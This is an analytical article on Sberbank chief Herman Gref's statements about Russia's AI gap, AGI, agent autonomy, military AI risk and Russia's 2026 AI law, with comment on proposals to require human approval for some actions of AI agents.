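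At AI Journey on 28 November, Sber showed its own prototype processor that calculates with light. It can perform more than a trillion operations a second, according to Коммерсантъ. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip performs close to 1,000 trillion in a format common in AI training, so the prototype is about a thousandth as fast, if the two counts are comparable. Belevtsev, Sber's head of technology, presented it mainly as a way to make inference cheaper and save energy. A successful version could free some GPUs for experiments, but not soon.

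### Can anyone measure the gap?

A tester could in principle check Gref's estimates by giving GigaChat and a series of Chinese and American models the same tasks, then looking up when each country's models first reached GigaChat's score. If Gref's September figures are right, GigaChat should have been about as good that month as the best American models of a year earlier, when OpenAI's GPT-5 had been out for a month.

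Even a fair test would measure the gap only roughly. If the leaders gain one point a month and GigaChat's score is uncertain by three points, the gap is uncertain by three months either way, which is too imprecise to distinguish Gref's "six" months from his "six to eight". The gap would also vary by subject. Frolov said Sber concentrates on Russian business, regulation and language, including the country's minority languages, so GigaChat could be close to the leaders in those areas and much further behind in mathematics or programming.

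MERA, a well-known set of tests for models in Russian, is not independent of Sber. It comes from the Russian AI industry association that Sber helped to found, and Sber's researchers worked on it. Gref and Frolov cited no independent comparison in their interviews and speeches, and "by all estimates" does not identify one. The claim that Russia is behind is well supported, since its leading developers admit it against their own commercial interest, but the six-month figure is essentially Sber's estimate of its own position.

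In June, Vedyakhin said the models Sber offers to developing countries would at first be "slower and not as smart" as those of Anthropic, Grok or DeepSeek, but would match the buyer's values.

Sber says it trained Ultra Preview, the large GigaChat model it released in November 2025, from scratch rather than adapting a foreign one. The model's design, however, closely follows DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had published in December 2024. Sber could use that design and still do all the training itself, because training produces the billions of numerical settings that hold what a model has learned. Developers everywhere reuse published designs, but this example does support Frolov's point that followers save work. Sber released a large model based on the design eleven months after DeepSeek published it. That interval measures how fast Sber adopted the design, not how well its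 model performs.

### Does half a year matter?

Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of the presidential administration, replied to Gref at GigaConf that the gap between models was becoming less important. He said that making models larger and better was running into limits, and that how people used a model and fitted it into "concrete reality" counted more. According to Life.ru, he thought the user's qualities and preparation now mattered more than the differences between models.

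Others close to Gref have said similar things. Vedyakhin told Reuters that models' parameter counts, a measure of their size, had reached "a saturation point", and that users needed affordable solutions to specific problems. At AI Journey in November, Putin said that even the newest models did not guarantee superiority unless people and autonomous systems worked together. РБК's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова* (2026) contrasts this with his earlier view that a monopoly on AI would make its owner "master of the world".

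Oreshkin has a point, since a bank does not need the world's best language model to score loans. Gref's remarks also support part of his argument. In June, Gref described China as behind the United States in developing AI but ahead in using it.

But developers can also improve a model without making it larger, through better data and training. Gref's claim in November that progress had sped up two to three times is hard to reconcile with the idea that models are close to a ceiling. For some uses, a small difference in quality determines whether a system is worth having. If an agent's accuracy at each step rises from 95% to 99%, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from about 60% to about 90%. Gref said at GigaConf that agents had become much more reliable within a year, which is as long as the lag he implies between Russia and the United States.

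## What does he expect of AGI, and how does he want AI regulated?

Gref expects developers to declare one of their next models AGI, a system with human-level general intelligence (Russian speakers often say "strong AI"). He is unsure whether any system will ever match the human brain, and he says none will replace the human mind. He said much less about regulation in his reported speeches of 2026, so one has to infer his position on it partly from Sber's interests.

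### AGI in name

In July 2023 Gref told Putin that everything was moving towards AI replacing him as head of the bank, but that remark concerned only his own job. He was more specific about AGI at GigaConf in September 2026, where he said the next models would be declared AGI, according to *Греф подчеркнул, что в будущем не будет «монстра»* (2026), a report by the Nizhny Novgorod news site В городе N that cites TASS.

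The word "declared" matters because no agreed test separates AGI from a very capable model, so a developer can announce AGI whenever that suits its business. Gref also told the conference it was "a big question" whether people could build a system equal to the human brain in its abilities and its *эффективность*, a word that covers both effectiveness and efficiency, ПРАЙМ reported. His doubt about efficiency is well founded, since a brain runs on about 20 watts, while one Nvidia H100 chip can draw 700 and a large model usually needs several. His doubt about ability is in tension with his claim, at the same conference, that large models had already overtaken the best human experts in finance. The statements are consistent only if he thinks a model can be called AGI without equalling the brain.

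He also said there would be no "monster" that would completely replace human reason. He expected AI to be a "very rational" complement to human ability that would make up for various shortcomings of the brain. He prefaced this with "it seems to me", and the reports include no argument for it.

Gref thinks the next problem will be how to combine a person with AI effectively. He looks forward to people using all of AI's capabilities "natively" in complex thinking, which he called a colossal breakthrough. He ruled it out for the end of the 2020s and placed it "at the turn from the thirties to the forties", which could mean around 2040 or any time in those two decades. He didn't say whether he meant brain implants or just better software.

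A model can write a 10,000-word analysis in a few minutes, but someone who reads 250 words a minute needs 40 minutes to read it and longer to check it. As models get faster, human reading and checking take up a larger share of the total time.

But a closer link is worth building only if the person still contributes something. Chess is a discouraging precedent. In tournaments of the mid-2000s, people working with chess programs could beat programs playing alone, but the human partners added less as the programs improved. Gref would presumably reply that a chess player's goal is fixed, whereas people in business still have to choose their goals. That would leave people a role in choosing goals, but by 2040 they may have little to contribute to the rest of the thinking.

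### His deputy sees no race

Two months earlier, Gref's first deputy, Alexander Vedyakhin, had a different emphasis. He told the Chinese outlet GeekPark during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that the task was "not a race for AGI" but practical AI under "controlled autonomy", according to Альянс в сфере искусственного интеллекта's *Alexander Vedyakhin* (2026). His reason was that current models cannot set their own goals. He co-wrote a Russian book on strong AI in 2021.

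Controlled autonomy, as he described it, depends on how much harm a mistake could do, which is small when an agent books the wrong ticket but can be large when it issues a bad loan. Agents should therefore prove reliable on routine tasks before they move into critical infrastructure. Sber already gives AI tasks with higher stakes than booking tickets. Vedyakhin said that AI negotiates with suppliers and completes some purchases by itself, and that at the end of 2025 the bank issued its first corporate loan in which no employee took part, from application to decision.

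The approach is sensible, but a reliability record takes a long time to build. If an agent completes *n* tasks without a mistake, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. Establishing a rate below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 flawless tasks, and a rate below one in a million, which a power grid operator might want, takes about 3 million. The tasks also have to resemble the ones that come later, because a clean record in buying office supplies is weak evidence about how an agent would handle a failing power station.

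Gref's and Vedyakhin's statements are compatible, since Gref was predicting what developers will call their models and Vedyakhin was describing what Sber should work on. Both play down the importance of reaching AGI first, which is a convenient view for Sber, since it estimates that it is about a year behind the Americans. The view may still be correct, because a bank can profit from reliable agents whether or not anyone calls them AGI.

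### Is AI still a child?

At a conference of Sber's corporate university on 23 October 2026, Gref said that however frightening or advanced AI seemed, it was "a child for now", according to РИА Новости. He said nearly all AI consists of large language models, which learn from human language and so are a product of human knowledge, from ancient times to the latest internet articles. He granted that AI is faster than people, misses nothing and notices every pattern, but said it has only the intellectual function and that emotions and feelings are "not about artificial intelligence".

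Вести.Ру summarises this as a claim that current systems have limited potential because they learn from knowledge people have already accumulated. The quotations are milder. In them, Gref says where the models' knowledge comes from and that they lack feelings, but he does not say that models can't discover anything new.

If he did mean that, mathematical results from that autumn refute it. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. The origin of the method is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) provides a clearer example. On 16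 October, a week before Gref's speech, an internal Claude model working without human input found the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard a certain logic problem is. OpenAI had its own refutation, but neither company had made the result public when Gref spoke.

A model that learns from human knowledge isn't necessarily confined to it. The axioms of mathematics imply every theorem that anyone can prove from them, but someone still has to find the proof. Besides training models on human text, developers now give them problems whose answers a program can check, such as proofs and code, and reward the attempts that work. The models can then learn methods that nobody has written down.

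Gref's point is more convincing where no such check exists. No program can determine within seconds whether a bank should open a delivery business, and the answer may take years to emerge in the market. On questions like that, a model depends more on what people have written about past cases.

His own later remarks also weaken the idea of a limit. At AI Journey on 26 November, he said that progress had sped up two to three times and that the year's most important change was AI's move from virtual space into the real world, РИА Новости reported. Sber showed its own humanoid robots the same day, according to a headline in РБК. A robot can gain knowledge that people didn't give it through language, by learning from its cameras and its own failed attempts to pick something up.

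Children grow up, so if Gref is right about both AI's "age" and the speed of its development, his comparison of AI to a child is a reason to prepare.

### The alarm of 2024

Gref described some of his own unease in the same October speech. He said that about two years earlier he had understood where everything was heading but not which functions AI would master. He had wondered where the limit was and "what will be left for us, people", because the tool people had invented was beginning to be *субъектный* (literally "a subject"), meaning that it acts on its own account and is no longer just an object people use. ПРАЙМ reports that he considered this unease over. He said such worries had gone, but then added that they had not disappeared and that new ones had taken their place.

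Gref said Russia had gone through this crisis "a little earlier than the rest", which is odd for a country a year behind the leaders in AI. He may have been thinking of people at Sber who followed the research closely.

One can describe AI as a subject, as Gref does, and still accept Vedyakhin's statement that models can't set their own goals. An agent told to negotiate a lower price with a supplier may choose whom to write to, what to offer and when to end the talks, although a person chose the aim. This limited agency can be enough to cause trouble, because the person may not foresee the agent's steps.

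Despite Gref's alarm, Sber has since planned to more than triple its yearly AI spending. He may have concluded that Sber could not stop the change and should take part in it. Many heads of AI companies reason this way, but if their fears are justified, this reasoning does nothing to reduce the danger.

The speed of AI's development still worries him, and he called it probably one of the biggest challenges of the day. The reports of the speech don't quote him proposing a slowdown, and a statement by him for or against a pause in AI development is hard to find. Direct statements by him about the danger of people losing control of AI are also hard to find. His remark about a tool becoming a subject comes close, and he may have discussed the danger more directly on other occasions.

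### The Manhattan Project comparison

Gref sounded more urgent about war. At Sber's breakfast in St Petersburg in June 2026, he warned of a "huge risk" that someone would try to use AI to gain a critical lead in military technology. He said this must not be allowed under any circumstances, and compared the present to the time of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. CEOInterviews' *Herman Gref on AI military applications* quotes the passage in Russian.

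He did not specify who should prevent such a lead, or how. States could agree to limit military AI, or the countries that are behind could try to catch up. The history he invoked is a better precedent for catching up. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, and the two countries agreed on limits only after decades of building more weapons. Putin used the same history to encourage investment in 2023, when he ranked AI with the Soviet atomic project.

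The comparison fits the fear that drives such a race, in which each side speeds up because it can't be sure how far the other has got. It fits the technology less well. The bomb was a single device that governments built in secret, and a test revealed it to everyone. Companies develop AI mainly for civilian customers and sell it openly, and the same model may write advertisements and plan air strikes, so a military lead is harder to see and to ban.

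At the same event Gref described Russia's gap with China as not critical, so he evidently does not think a half-year lead is decisive by itself. It could become decisive if progress keeps accelerating, or if a country applies its models to weapons much faster than its rivals. If Putin is right that the newest models don't guarantee superiority, an army with the better model could still lose.

### What Gref has said about rules

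In these speeches, Gref comes closest to demanding international rules when he warns about military AI. Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister, explicitly called for such rules on 8 October. According to the government's newspaper, Российская газета, he wanted common rules that countries would recognise and that would set a framework for using AI without restricting the technology. He also argued that every technology starts out unregulated, and that the question of rules arises once it is in mass use.

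Reports of Gref's September and October speeches don't quote him on whether to legislate early or late, who should answer for an AI's mistakes, or whether Russia should restrict foreign models. At GigaConf he advised each company to judge for itself how far to trust agents, which suggests he prefers to leave that judgement to the company using the system rather than to a regulator. His advice doesn't cover cases where a customer suffers from a risk that the company found acceptable.

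Sber has shown some support for voluntary codes. In October 2021 it was among the first companies to sign a Russian code of AI ethics, which places responsibility for an AI system's consequences on people and organisations. The AI association that Sber helped to found has since adopted another code, together with doctors, for medicine and healthcare. Such codes place little burden on a company, since it helps to write them and no court enforces them.

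### The law of July 2026

Russia now also has an AI law, described in РАПСИ's *Госдума приняла закон о суверенных и национальных моделях ИИ* (2026), a report from a legal news agency. The government introduced the bill on 25 June 2026, and the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed it on 8 July. The main provisions took effect on 1 September, and those on sovereign and national models follow on 1 March 2027.

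A *sovereign* model is developed at every stage by a Russian company, and its whole development, including training, can be technically reproduced. A *national* model also comes from a Russian developer but may contain foreign components, including other large models, if these have an open licence. Both kinds must run and store data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia and pass a check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values".

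The government may decide where organisations can use only such models. In banking and other parts of the financial market, it needs the central bank's agreement. Information systems that already use large models are exempt until 1 September 2032 if they keep and process their data in Russia. These rules fall well short of a general ban on foreign AI, which, according to BFM.ru, the revised bill had already ruled out in June.

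The law is otherwise light. Large platforms must let users label AI-generated content, but users decide whether to do so. Developers may train AI on other people's works without permission if the works are public and can be analysed without technical barriers. The law creates no new offences or penalties. Grigorenko told Вести.Ру in September that it contained no bans and that the government was not planning a second package of measures.

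Russia's AI law applies only to models with at least a billion parameters. The older kind of AI that decides on loans usually has far fewer, so the law largely excludes the Sber systems that most directly affect people's lives.

An expert draft published in October would go further by creating a register of trusted AI systems, letting people refuse to deal with AI in some cases, and requiring a human to review significant decisions. Бобров describes the draft in *Закон для нейросети* (2026), a Российская газета article in which people from technology companies explain why they find AI hard to regulate. Valentin Malykh, who heads language model development at MWS AI, part of the telecoms group MTS, says that new leading models now appear every week, while an average bill took the last Duma about half a year. The July law took only 13 days, so parliament can move quickly when the government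 wants it to, but outsiders then get little time to find the faults in a bill.

The entrepreneur Denis Astafyev objects more convincingly that a mistake can arise at any stage, because one company builds a model, another adapts it and someone else acts on its answer. He would regulate particular uses according to their risk, with monitoring and repeated checks in medicine but not for a program that makes greeting cards. Sber faces this problem mostly when it sells its models, because when the bank uses its own model to refuse a loan, it fills all three roles and nobody else is to blame. If another firm adapts GigaChat and a customer loses money, Sber has good reason to want a rule that spares the developer from blame.

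### How the rules would affect Sber

The law protects Sber as an AI developer and may also restrict it as a bank. If the government and the central bank require banks to use Russian models for some of their work, Sber can use GigaChat, while its rivals must build a model or buy one, possibly from Sber. The law also gives developers access to state data for training.

The protection is weaker than it looks, because a rival could adapt an open Chinese model and apply for national status. Sber would gain more if the government favoured sovereign models, but Sber would then have to show that GigaChat qualifies as one. Its claim to have trained Ultra Preview from scratch helps, but the model's Chinese design and Sber's American chips may count against it, depending on criteria that the government was still writing in the autumn.

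Small developers have more reason to worry about the new rules. The Duma rejected amendments that would have made it simpler for small and medium-sized firms to get national status and created state computing infrastructure for training national models. Bobrov warns that large companies can afford the tests and lawyers needed to meet new requirements, so rules meant to make AI safe may also strengthen the biggest firms.

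Even the draft's human review might cost Sber little. If the bank refused 100,000 applications a month and one applicant in ten asked for a review, 25 employees could do the work, each checking 20 files a day, or about 400 a month. Russia's personal data law already lets people object to some decisions made entirely by computer. But requiring an employee to approve every loan in advance would undo most of the automation.

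### Putin's limits on agents

Putin set out his own position at AI Journey on 26 November 2026, at Sber's invitation. He wanted effective protection for the state, critical infrastructure, citizens and business, without excessive bans or attempts to block new technology, Вести.Ру reported. He proposed updating the national AI strategy and called for sovereign models, according to the magazine Профиль's *Путин предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ* (2026). He also said foreigners must not be able to switch off Russian technology "with one press of a button", and cited the foreign companies that had left Russia to illustrate the danger, according to Москва 24, a Moscow news channel.

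All of this suits Sber, but Putin's other proposal may not. He said Russia must define which actions AI agents may not take without a human, Москва 24 reported. He also recalled the "black October" of 2026, which specialists named for that month's surge in AI-assisted cyberattacks, according to РБК.

A limit on agents that move money or change critical systems would be easy to defend after a month like that October, but it would conflict with Gref's plan for a fully autonomous organisation by the end of 2029. If the limit covered large loans, Sber would have to put employees back into a process it has only just removed them from.
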